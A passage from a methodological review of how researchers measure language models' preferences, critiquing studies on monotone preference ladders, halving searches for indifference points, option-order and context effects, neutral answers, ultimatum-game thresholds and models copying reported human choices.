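Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models tested with and without it. The gains were 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, but only four in Opus 4.6 and two in Nemotron. The score fell by nine points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. A weakness of the GPT-5.4 results is that the researchers capped replies at 150 or 200 tokens and dropped any without a readable answer. If the models ran out of tokens on hard questions, the remaining answers would over-represent easy ones.

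Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best with and without reasoning, and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral matched the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they can't test this with their data.

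The scores also varied by subject. Personal freedom averaged 38% without reasoning and 39% with it, religion 40% and 43%, and life and species 68% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom found in their training data. But religion has only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so a few awkwardly worded steps could produce the same differences. US politics would be a better test of this idea because it is also contested and has 29 ladders.

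### How much incoherence the scores show

#### Flat curves pass

A model that chooses the outside statement at all seven steps has a curve of seven zeros. This isn't incoherent, since a model might reasonably prefer saving a life to any version of ten happy minutes. But the trial is censored, because the flip, if there is one, lies beyond the ladder. Because the curve never falls, it still counts as a success under strict monotonicity, even though the trial never tested the model's preferences.

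Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves are monotone but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend, so at least 22% are monotone without rising significantly.

GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning shows the opposite pattern. 86.1% of its curves trend upward but only 25.3% are monotone, so at least 60.8% rise overall but dip somewhere. Nano responds to the steps more often than Opus does, which gives its curves more chances to dip.

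Flat curves also make the effect of reasoning harder to interpret, because the share of curves with a rising trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on. Nano's improvement can't come from flat curves alone, because with reasoning at least 35% of its curves both rise significantly and never dip, compared with at most 25.3% without it. The totals don't show whether the same is true of the other five models.

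#### One dip fails the whole curve

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% looks large partly because the two figures count different things. The first is a share of single answers, and the second is a share of curves with no dip in any of six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of curves would have no dips.

By the same all-or-nothing standard, the models did slightly worse on direct comparisons than on the curves. On average, they ranked 54 of the 100 ladders without error, compared with 59.5% on the curves. This comparison isn't exact either, because a perfect ranking requires 42 correct answers, but it removes most of the apparent gap.

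The gap remains for some models. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked 70 ladders perfectly, but only 41.3% of its curves were monotone. With reasoning, it ranked 85 perfectly, and 58.6% of its curves were monotone. These results are the clearest signs that a model can recognise the better of two versions and still fail to favour it consistently when comparing it with something else.

#### Twenty answers that are nearly two

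At temperature 0, a model asked the same question ten times will almost always give the same answer. Each win rate is therefore based on about two separate answers, one for each order of the options. Most win rates should be near 0%, 50% or 100%, and a win rate can drop sharply if the answer changes in only one order.

Copies also make the trend test overstate the evidence. Suppose a model picks the ladder step in only one of the two orders at steps 6 and 7, and never at steps 1 to 5. With ten copies of each answer, the test counts 20 wins in 140 answers, all at the top two steps, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But there are only two wins among 14 separate answers, and chance alone would put both in the top two steps about 7% of the time.

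Ajayi and colleagues treat the reversals as contradictions between firm choices, noting that the models' win rates are near 0 or 1. Temperature 0 would produce such win rates even if a model were almost indifferent, because a drop in an option's probability from 51% to 49% changes the answer in all ten copies. The token probabilities would show whether a dip in win rate reflected a near-tie or a real reversal.

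The researchers scored the GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, by token probabilities instead of written answers. If they did not round those probabilities, exact ties between steps would be very rare, and even a tiny fall would fail a curve that would pass with rounded values. This could explain some of the gap between the base model's 10.1% and the assistant version's 79.5%.

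#### Models wrote and judged the ladders

Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 approved them, so the order of the steps might reflect habits that models share. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the tested models agreed with the order in 97.3% of direct comparisons. If a model ranks the steps one way and then chooses otherwise, its choices are inconsistent with its own ranking, regardless of who wrote the ladder.

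That reply works only for steps on which the model agrees. The average can hide errors on neighbouring steps, because only six of the 21 pairs are neighbours and the rest include easy comparisons, such as step 1 against step 7. If all the errors fell on neighbouring steps, the models would be wrong on about 9% of those pairs, which is enough to account for many of the dips. A better analysis would count a dip as a contradiction only if the same model had ranked those two steps correctly in both orders.

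Some neighbouring steps may also be too similar to tell apart, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A "slight pleasantness" is clearly better than a "faint flicker of contentment" when the two are compared directly, but the difference could disappear when each is compared with an alligator's life. The steps also differ in style. Step 4 of the happiness ladder is one plain sentence, while its neighbours are longer and more vivid, and step 7 mentions involuntary tears. In the slides' example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose the happiness over the alligator between steps 3 and 4, and again between steps 6 and 7. If dips cluster at step 4 across many ladders, the wording would be a likely cause.

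#### A dip is not always a second boundary

A drop in win rate from 100% to 60% fails strict monotonicity, but the model still prefers both steps to the outside statement. The boundary is where the win rate crosses 50%, so this drop adds no flip and creates no cycle. Since 40% of curves fail strict monotonicity, at most 40% have more than one boundary, and the real share could be much lower.

In their supplementary material, Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that is more useful than strict monotonicity for planning a boundary search. They label a step as a win or a loss only if its win rate is statistically distinguishable from 50%, and call a curve erratic if the labels change more than once. Small dips and ties between the two orders therefore don't count.

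### Noise, several orderings or trouble with graded text

Noise changes an answer only when the two options are close, so the same amount of noise will produce fewer dips on a subject whose ladder statements nearly always win or lose. This weakens Ajayi and colleagues' argument that noise would affect every subject equally and so can't explain the dips.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides better evidence against simple noise. The study had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each item has one underlying score plus independent noise, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

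The models broke this rule more than such noise would cause. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several orderings, each coherent by itself. Suppose a model uses the orderings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often, with the best item first. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Together these preferences form a cycle, although no single ordering contains one. Such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. In the car dilemma, the estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for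 Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for people.

This could turn the flip point into a range. If half of a model's answers come from a preference ordering that flips at $40 and half from one that flips at $400, the model accepts $100 about half the time. A search that samples one answer per question could end almost anywhere between $40 and $400.

But a fixed mixture can't explain dips on a ladder if every ordering ranks the steps correctly, because each ordering's win rate then rises or stays level as the steps improve, and so does their average. A dip requires either an ordering that misranks the steps or a mixture whose proportions change with the wording. MINT's slides treat the base model's low score as strong support for the view that base models combine many personas. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because personas in fixed proportions, each with sensible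 preferences, would still produce monotone curves.

Several orderings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues estimated 4.9 orderings for OLMo 3 7B on questions about city populations and 4.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B on questions about half-lives. These questions have correct answers, so the multiple orderings probably reflect patchy knowledge or competing rules of thumb.

Models may also struggle with graded descriptions in general. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether a model's probability estimates moved steadily in the right direction as the evidence became stronger. The estimates of five models, including Opus 4.6, reversed direction on 27–47% of the items. These were judgements about likelihood, so a lack of stable values can't be the cause.

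The evidence for a single boundary is stronger when the options are described by numbers. Cedro and colleagues found sharp, monotone boundaries in most of their money offers, with exceptions at round sums. Buchanan and Foster also ran a continuity test, which, like a boundary search, gradually moves one portfolio past a fixed alternative. All twelve models passed, but the test requires only that the preference changes somewhere along the way, so a model whose choice flipped three times would also pass.

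People don't always have a single switching point either. Bruner (2008) reports that 13.2% of participants in an experiment by Holt and Laury switched more than once on a price list. Bruner found that instructions emphasising how the payment worked cut multiple switching from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another. *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List* (Yu, Zhang and Zuo, 2021) also reports that a substantial proportion of people switch back and forth, which researchers usually take as a sign of poor decision-making.

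These results are for lists of numbers, and Ajayi and colleagues collected no human data on their ladders. They expect a coherent chooser to score close to 100%, but nobody knows whether people would.

### What extra flips do to a halving search

A single extra pair of flips can change the result of a halving search. Suppose a model chooses between $31 today and a larger sum in a week. It answers NOW when the larger sum is below $60, LATER from $60 to $99, NOW again from $100 to $119, and LATER from $120 upwards. Its choice therefore flips at $60, $100 and $120.

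Two researchers search for the boundary, both starting from $31 and rounding midpoints down to whole dollars. One caps the later sum at 20 times the immediate sum, or $620, and the other at 15 times, or $465. The model answers NOW at the bottom of both ranges and LATER at the top, so neither researcher has reason to suspect a problem.

| Question | Cap of $620 | Cap of $465 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $325: LATER | $248: LATER |
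| 2 | $178: LATER | $139: LATER |
| 3 | $104: NOW | $85: LATER |
| 4 | $141: LATER | $58: NOW |
| 5 | $122: LATER | $71: LATER |
| 6 | $113: NOW | $64: LATER |
| 7 | $117: NOW | $61: LATER |
| 8 | $119: NOW | $59: NOW |
| 9 | $120: LATER | $60: LATER |
| Boundary | $120 | $60 |
| Discount rate k | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The first search happens to test $104, which is in the exceptional range, and discards everything below it. The second jumps from $139 to $85 and misses that range. Both boundaries are real, but the discount rates they imply differ by a factor of three because of a cap that has nothing to do with the model.

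The log of each search can't reveal whether the model has more than one boundary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that their search log shows how consistent and noisy the model's preferences are. But a halving search tests only smaller sums after a LATER and only larger sums after a NOW. Every sum that got LATER is therefore larger than every sum that got NOW, so the log always looks as if there were one clean boundary.

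A second search with a different cap can reveal extra boundaries with few additional questions. If the two searches find different boundaries under greedy decoding, the choice must flip at least three times, but two searches that agree could still have missed other flips. On a seven-step ladder there is little reason to rely on a halving search, since asking about every step takes only four more questions.

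## What should move a boundary, and what should not

Repeated searches may end at the same sum for reasons unrelated to value. For example, a model might flip at $60 every time only because the researcher always lists the later payment second. A boundary that reflects a preference should move when the stakes change but not when only the presentation does.

A model can easily pass one half of this test while failing the other. If it waits for any sum above $60, however long the delay, its boundary stays the same under every rewording but also doesn't move when the delay changes. If its boundary moves with every change to the prompt, it will also move when the delay gets longer, but that shift is little evidence that the model takes the delay into account.

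A known discount rate also predicts how far the boundary should move. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.05 who gives up $31 today for about $42 in one week should need about $53 in two weeks, because doubling the delay doubles the premium.

### Swapping the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran both halves of the test on 30 models, using one investment choice: $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. They varied five things:

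- the larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000)
- the deadline by which the investment should pay off (none, or one of nine from one month to 50 years)
- the order of the two options
- the option labels (a and b, or x and y)
- the framing of the prompt (eight versions)

This gives 3 × 10 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 960 prompts per model. The order of the options had the clearest effect. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year option when the prompt had no deadline.

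| Model | Ten-year option second | Ten-year option first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Haiku chose the long-term investment every time it came second but only 23% of the time when it came first, so reversing the order changed its choice in 77% of otherwise identical pairs of prompts. Its overall rate of 62% is therefore weak evidence of a mild preference for that investment. Opus chose the long-term investment more than 90% of the time in either position, so its overall rate of 94% is much better evidence of a preference.

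If a model favours whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders can produce what looks like an indifference point. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always chose the first option, and gave the same answer in both orders on at most 6% of pairs. Averaged over both orders, it chose the ten-year option 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with deadlines of one, two and five years. A researcher who fitted a curve to these averages would mistake the order effect for near-indifference.

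Haiku tends to choose the second option and this Qwen model the first, so no standard correction would work for both. The result of a check on one question also may not hold for another. Without a deadline, the same Qwen model gave the same answer in both orders on 92% of pairs.

#### Position matters most near the boundary

GPT-5.4's gap between the two orders is only about 8 percentage points overall, but it is larger on the closest choices. Without a deadline, GPT-5.4 always chose the ten-year option when it paid $300,000 or $500,000, but chose it on only 62.5% of prompts when it paid $100,000.

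All of GPT-5.4's order effect must therefore come from the 32 prompts with $100,000, 16 in each order. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option 12 times out of 16 when it came second and 8 times out of 16 when it came first, a gap of 25 percentage points. The same calculation for Opus gives 14 out of 16 when the option came second and 12 out of 16 when it came first.

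This matches what Buchanan and Foster found for portfolios, and it matters for a halving search because most of the search's questions fall near the boundary.

#### Searching once in each order

The remedy is to run the whole search twice, once with the later payment first and once with it second. A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that b is the true indifference point, s is how much the log-odds of LATER rise per dollar, and p is how much the second position adds to an option's log-odds compared with a neutral position. If the first position takes away the same amount, then at a later sum of x:

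LATER second: log-odds = s(x − b) + p

LATER first: log-odds = s(x − b) − p

Setting each expression to zero gives the two boundaries:

LATER second: x = b − p/s

LATER first: x = b + p/s

The midpoint of the two boundaries is b, and the gap between them is 2p/s. If b is $64, s is 0.1 and p is 1, the searches end at about $54 and $74. The researcher should report both boundaries and the midpoint, because the $20 gap shows how much the result depends on position. With a steeper slope of 2 per dollar, the same position effect would separate the boundaries by only $1.

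Two searches take about 20 questions instead of ten. Randomising the order within a single search avoids the extra questions but gives a less reliable result. In the example, the model's answer to any sum between $54 and $74 depends on which order it gets, so the search could end almost anywhere in that range.

The midpoint is accurate only if position has an equally strong effect in both orders. If a model always picks the second option, the search in one order will find LATER at every sum and the search in the other will find NOW at every sum. Both trials are censored, and together they show that position decided the choice throughout the range. The middle of the range would be a meaningless estimate of the boundary.

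### Form and content

Changing the labels from a and b to x and y had much less effect than changing the order. Most models in the investment test gave nearly the same answers with either set of labels, although several families were less stable at deadlines of one to five years.

Whether the eight framings should move the boundary is harder to judge. They varied the role of the decision-maker (an individual, the head of a household or a committee), the kind of reasoning the prompt asked for, and whether it emphasised trade-offs or long-term thinking. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others' barely changed.

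Some of this movement may be legitimate. A committee may reasonably plan further ahead than one person. An instruction to think about the long term should make a model more willing to wait, so it is a failure if the boundary doesn't move. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, only two of 12 models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded strongly to such an instruction, and some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient.

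In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models play economic games and explicitly separated changes that affected only the prompt's form from changes to its content. The first kind included listing the actions in the opposite order or presenting a character description as a table, and the second included making the character selfish or describing an action as exploitative.

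Changing a prompt's content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changing its form did so in 8 of 71. Most of the significant shifts therefore came from changes that might matter. But some changes of form had large effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. A preference can't explain these drops, because the payoffs and the wording stayed the same.

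### The task around the question

Researchers usually present a choice to a model as a bare question, but in ordinary use models often make choices in the middle of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions during four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script) and in a neutral version with no task. Each model reasoned for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The main patterns were similar when the models answered immediately.

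In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" and which had a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the sampling temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about what chance would produce. A model that passes a paraphrase test can still change its choices when the context changes.

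It's often reasonable for a writer to choose differently for different audiences. A vlogger and a schoolchild might disagree about which country is cooler. But across the five models, context changed 31% of the comparisons on democracy and life expectancy, compared with 40% on the subjective traits. Japan's life expectancy is the same in an essay and a vlog, so adapting to the audience can't justify all of these changes.

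#### Exchange rates in different contexts

The second experiment used 50 outcomes from the set Mazeika and colleagues had fitted utilities to, covering human lives, money, animals, AI and world events. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues compared how strongly the models valued the outcomes by giving "no change" a utility of zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose averting a death has a utility of 2 when the model is writing a news article and 3 when it's writing a Reddit post, while receiving $1 million has a utility of 1 in both cases. The ratio then increases by a factor of 1.5, from 2 to 3.

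For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest ratio in any of the five contexts by the smallest. The median result was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the medians for the five models averaged 2.47. They conclude that an exchange rate describes a model in a particular context, not just the model.

Part of the 2.47 may be noise, since the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest, even if context has no effect. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times. A ratio of utilities also shows how many units of one good are worth one unit of another only if utility rises in proportion to the amount. If an outcome is nearly as neutral as "no change", its utility is close to zero, so dividing by it can turn a small change in utility into a huge change in the ratio. This may explain why the shift exceeded 38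 times for the most extreme 5% of pairs.

The researchers avoided most of that last problem by comparing every outcome with receiving $1 million or $100 million. Even then, the value of human life shifted by factors of 1.84 and 1.93. Context also reversed some rankings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

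Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether such shifts come from a change in the model's preferences or in its guess about what the user wants. Either way, a researcher who wants to know how a model will choose in a task should search for the boundary within that task.

Asking the question without added context is not a safe default, because all five models ranked Global North countries higher in the neutral context than on average across contexts. The neutral answers were therefore near one end of the range. Searching for a boundary in five contexts and both orders would take about 100 questions, far fewer than the 500 answers Cedro and colleagues collected per boundary.

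### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

A forced choice also controls the presentation by leaving out the answers "equal" and "it depends". Adding them gives the model more ways to answer without changing what either option is worth. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered both answers to 24 models comparing pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. Forced choices therefore record many preferences that a model wouldn't express if it could give a neutral answer.

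The researchers also had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and ranked the 16 values by which actions the models chose. They then compared this ranking with the one from the abstract comparisons:

- When both tasks forced a choice, the agreement varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2.
- When only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, agreement rose in most models, and Llama's correlation reached about 0.7.
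- When both tasks allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences, since their rankings leave out neutral answers. The later fall occurs because too few pairs remain. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 pairs are left to rank all 16 values, and each value appears in an average of 1.5 pairs. A correlation based on so few choices is a poor measure of whether the model's preferences agree.

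Adding a neutral option to a boundary search can produce two flip points instead of one. Suppose a model takes $31 today when the later sum is below $50, answers "equal" or "it depends" from $50 to $80, and waits for anything larger. A forced choice would put the boundary somewhere between $50 and $80 without showing how wide that range is.

The two neutral answers, "equal" and "it depends", also mean different things. If $31 today and $60 in a week are equal to the model, it should prefer $61 in a week to $31 today. A model that still answers "equal" at $61, $65 and $70 is either ignoring small differences or using "equal" loosely. "It depends" may mean that the prompt lacks a fact the model needs, such as whether the user's rent is due. The researcher can add that fact and see whether the model then chooses.

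Some models overuse neutral answers. The Mistral 8B models that Mahajan and colleagues tested gave them in nearly all the dilemmas, so a search that allowed neutral answers might find no boundary. The most informative design runs the search twice, first with neutral answers allowed, to find the undecided range, and then without them, to find where in that range the choice flips.

### Changing the deadline

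The investment test also changed the stakes by giving the investor a deadline. A payment in ten years is useless to someone who needs the money within two, however large it is. At deadlines of one, two and five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a sensible model should never choose the ten-year option.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
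| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

*How often each model chose the ten-year option*

Qwen3-4B gradually becomes more willing to choose the ten-year option as the deadline moves from one year to five, even though the money would still arrive too late to meet it. A boundary therefore has to move to the right place when the stakes change, not just move in response.

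Opus and GPT-5.4 switched at the right deadline. The other Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4 Mini also chose correctly at least 95% of the time with deadlines of one to five years. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose correctly less than half the time, worse than guessing.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", instead of working out which payment arrives in time. But the larger payment always arrived after exactly ten years, so the rule and the correct reasoning predict the same choices at every deadline below ten years.

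The smaller Claude models provide better evidence for their view. At a ten-year deadline, they nearly always chose the ten-year option, but at 20 and 50 years their choice often depended on the order of the options. Both payments arrive in time at all three deadlines, so a model that checked only for late payment should choose the same way at each. These models may just be matching the number in the deadline to the one in the option. A direct test would be to move the larger payment to seven years and check whether the switch moves there too.

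### Paying a model to refuse

The clearest test of stakes changes the payoff by a known amount, so that the researcher can calculate where the boundary should move. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed, and if not, both normally get nothing.

A responder who cared only about points would accept any offer, since even 10 points is better than none. People often reject low offers anyway, and researchers conventionally put their threshold at about a third of the total. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, a responder who rejects the offer receives 40 points, so one who cares only about points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

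Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish a model that follows the payoffs from one that reproduces the human threshold. Both would reject 20 and accept 45, but at 37 the model that follows the payoffs would reject and the other would accept. In the original design, the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never made themselves an offer in that range.

Bin Tareaf therefore set nine offers in advance, six below 40 points (10, 20, 25, 30, 33 and 37) and three at 40, 45 and 50. Every model responded to each offer in 20 games, both when rejection earned 0 points and when it earned 40. The twelve models fall into six groups.

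| Response when rejection pays 40 instead of 0 | Models and thresholds |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoff requires | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rises | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold falls | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Threshold stays the same | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| No threshold when rejection pays 40 | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B |
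| Threshold appears at the human value | Qwen3-32B (none to 30) |

R1-Distill, a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices matched the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% across all models. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

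Bin Tareaf classifies Qwen2.5-7B as moving only part of the way. But if the model's threshold of 40 means that it rejects offers up to and including 40, it loses nothing, because accepting and rejecting 40 pay the same. Mistral's threshold ended closer to the correct value than it began, but it moved in the wrong direction, since paying the model to reject offers made it reject fewer.

An average rejection rate would not show any of this. A model that rejected exactly the six offers below 40 would have the same rejection rate, 67%, as one that rejected two-thirds of all offers at random.

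Bin Tareaf argues that only a threshold that moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes. That is a reasonable minimum, but passing proves little on its own, since a calculator that compared each offer with 40 would pass too. R1-Distill was also the only reasoning-trained model, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so some of the others may have failed because they didn't do the comparison.

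All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and several, such as Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral 7B, are old. Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't show how frontier models behave. In the investment test, larger and newer models responded to deadlines much better than small ones, so they might also do better here. But even Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the latest models.

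### When a threshold may be remembered

When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, Qwen3-32B rejected offers from 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was therefore close to the human one, although a threshold of 40 would have earned more points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary.

The idea is plausible because the ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics. A model's training data probably contains many descriptions of people rejecting offers of less than about a third of the total. The model could learn that pattern and reproduce it without weighing the points. The same could happen with any well-known questionnaire, including the MCQ-27.

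The evidence that Qwen3-32B was recalling human behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the human threshold appeared only in the unfamiliar version of the game. Recall should also have produced that threshold in the ordinary version, where people show it.

A slightly generous responder would also produce this threshold. Suppose the responder values each point for the proposer at w of a point for itself, and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. If rejecting pays the responder R points, it should accept an offer of x when:

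x + w(100 − x) > R

With R at 40, accepting 33 requires a w above 0.10, and rejecting 30 requires a w below 0.14. A responder with a w of 0.12 would therefore make the same choices as Qwen3-32B. That responder would accept every offer in the ordinary game, which would explain why the model had no threshold there.

A third payoff would separate the two explanations. Solving for the offer at which the responder is indifferent gives:

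x = (R − 100w)/(1 − w)

| Points for rejecting | Responder who wants only points | Slightly generous responder (w = 0.12) | Remembered human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9 | about 33 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 | about 33 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | about 33 |

The last two columns are almost the same at 40 points but far apart at 20 and 60. To rule out memory, a researcher should therefore test several payoffs and avoid those where a plausible preference happens to match the human result.

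Another of Bin Tareaf's games gives stronger evidence that Qwen3-32B reproduces familiar results. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, people often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Generosity can't explain these defections, because defecting no longer had any advantage.

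Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment doesn't solve the problem. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name the game from its instructions didn't predict how it played.

#### A prediction of what people would do

A model can also produce a human-like boundary by estimating what people would choose. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a DeepSeek model preferred 15 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 14 cents. When the researchers asked how it knew this, it replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and that its answer came from "a model of common human decision-making".

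This explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, because models can give plausible reasons that had no influence on their choices. But it raises a problem for the method. If the model was predicting a typical person's answer, the 14 cents is an estimate of human patience, even though the question asked what the model would prefer.

One check is to search for the boundary twice, first asking what the model would choose and then asking what most people would choose. If the two boundaries still match each time the stakes change, the researcher has no evidence that the first question measures anything beyond the second. If they separate, the model at least treats the two questions differently.

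#### Copying choices about invented currencies

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models copy human choices when the models can't have learned the answer in training. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the two were worth exactly the same. They also told the models that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

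The models then chose between a certain payment in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery was always worth 10. When the certain payment was also worth 10, the reported human preference swayed 37.5% of the simulated participants. That share fell to 17% when the certain payment was worth only 5, so that copying people meant giving up half the money.

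In a second experiment, people were reported to have chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This gave no reason to think they preferred either currency, because anyone would choose the larger amount if the two were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In the written answers that Yechiam and Tarabeih reviewed, GPT-4o always took such choices to mean that people preferred Tenits.

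In a third experiment, the boundary moved to wherever people reportedly put theirs. The models decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. Before choosing, they read about an invented experiment on people. In one version, most people rejected the bet once the possible loss reached $4. In the other, most people rejected it only when the possible loss reached $7.

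The researchers converted each flip into a measure of loss aversion, λ, by dividing the $6 gain by the largest loss accepted and by the smallest loss rejected, then averaging the two results. A flip between $3 and $4 gives a λ of 1.75, and a flip between $6 and $7 gives 0.93. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the first report and 0.93 to 0.94 after the second, so its boundary almost exactly matched the people's. GPT-4o's average moved in the same direction but less far, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of people in the report, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference to either model.

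These experiments put the human choices in the prompt, so they don't show that a model copies choices it read about in training. The two models also date from 2024. But the results show that a boundary can look precise and consistent even when the model has copied it from people's choices. A researcher should therefore keep typical human answers out of the prompt and use sums and payoffs that differ from those in published experiments. A boundary search soon moves away from the published amounts automatically.

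When GPT-4o answered all the coin-toss questions at once instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal. A model may therefore be less likely to copy reported human behaviour when it is given a list of choices than in a search, which has to ask about one amount at a time.

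## Whether boundaries agree across formats and predict behaviour

If a flip point measures how much a model values something, asking about the same thing in a different format should give the same value, and that value should help predict what the model does in other tasks. Most of the evidence on both points comes from stated prices, fitted utilities and questionnaires rather than boundary searches.

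### Two questions about one price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge prices for a user whose preferences appeared in the prompt in a sentence or two. The models answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms:

- What is the most the user would pay for this item?
- How much would the price of offer B have to change to make the user indifferent between A and B?

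The second answer is an indifference point, which the model states directly instead of revealing it through choices. The answers to the first question determine what it should be. The user's gain from an offer is the most they would pay minus the listed price, so:

price change for B = (most for B − price of B) − (most for A − price of A)

Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B, which is faster, costs $360. The model's answers put the most the user would pay at $300 for A and $420 for B. The user would then gain $80 from A and $60 from B, so B's price would have to fall by $20 to make the two equally good. If the model's answer in the other format is that B could cost $10 more, the two formats differ by $30, or about 10% of the average price. They also differ on which flight to book.

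Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 300 questions from every model. For each user description and type of item, they then chose the set of dollar values that best reproduced all the average answers. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns show how often, across 48 pairs of offers, results from the two formats differed significantly and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

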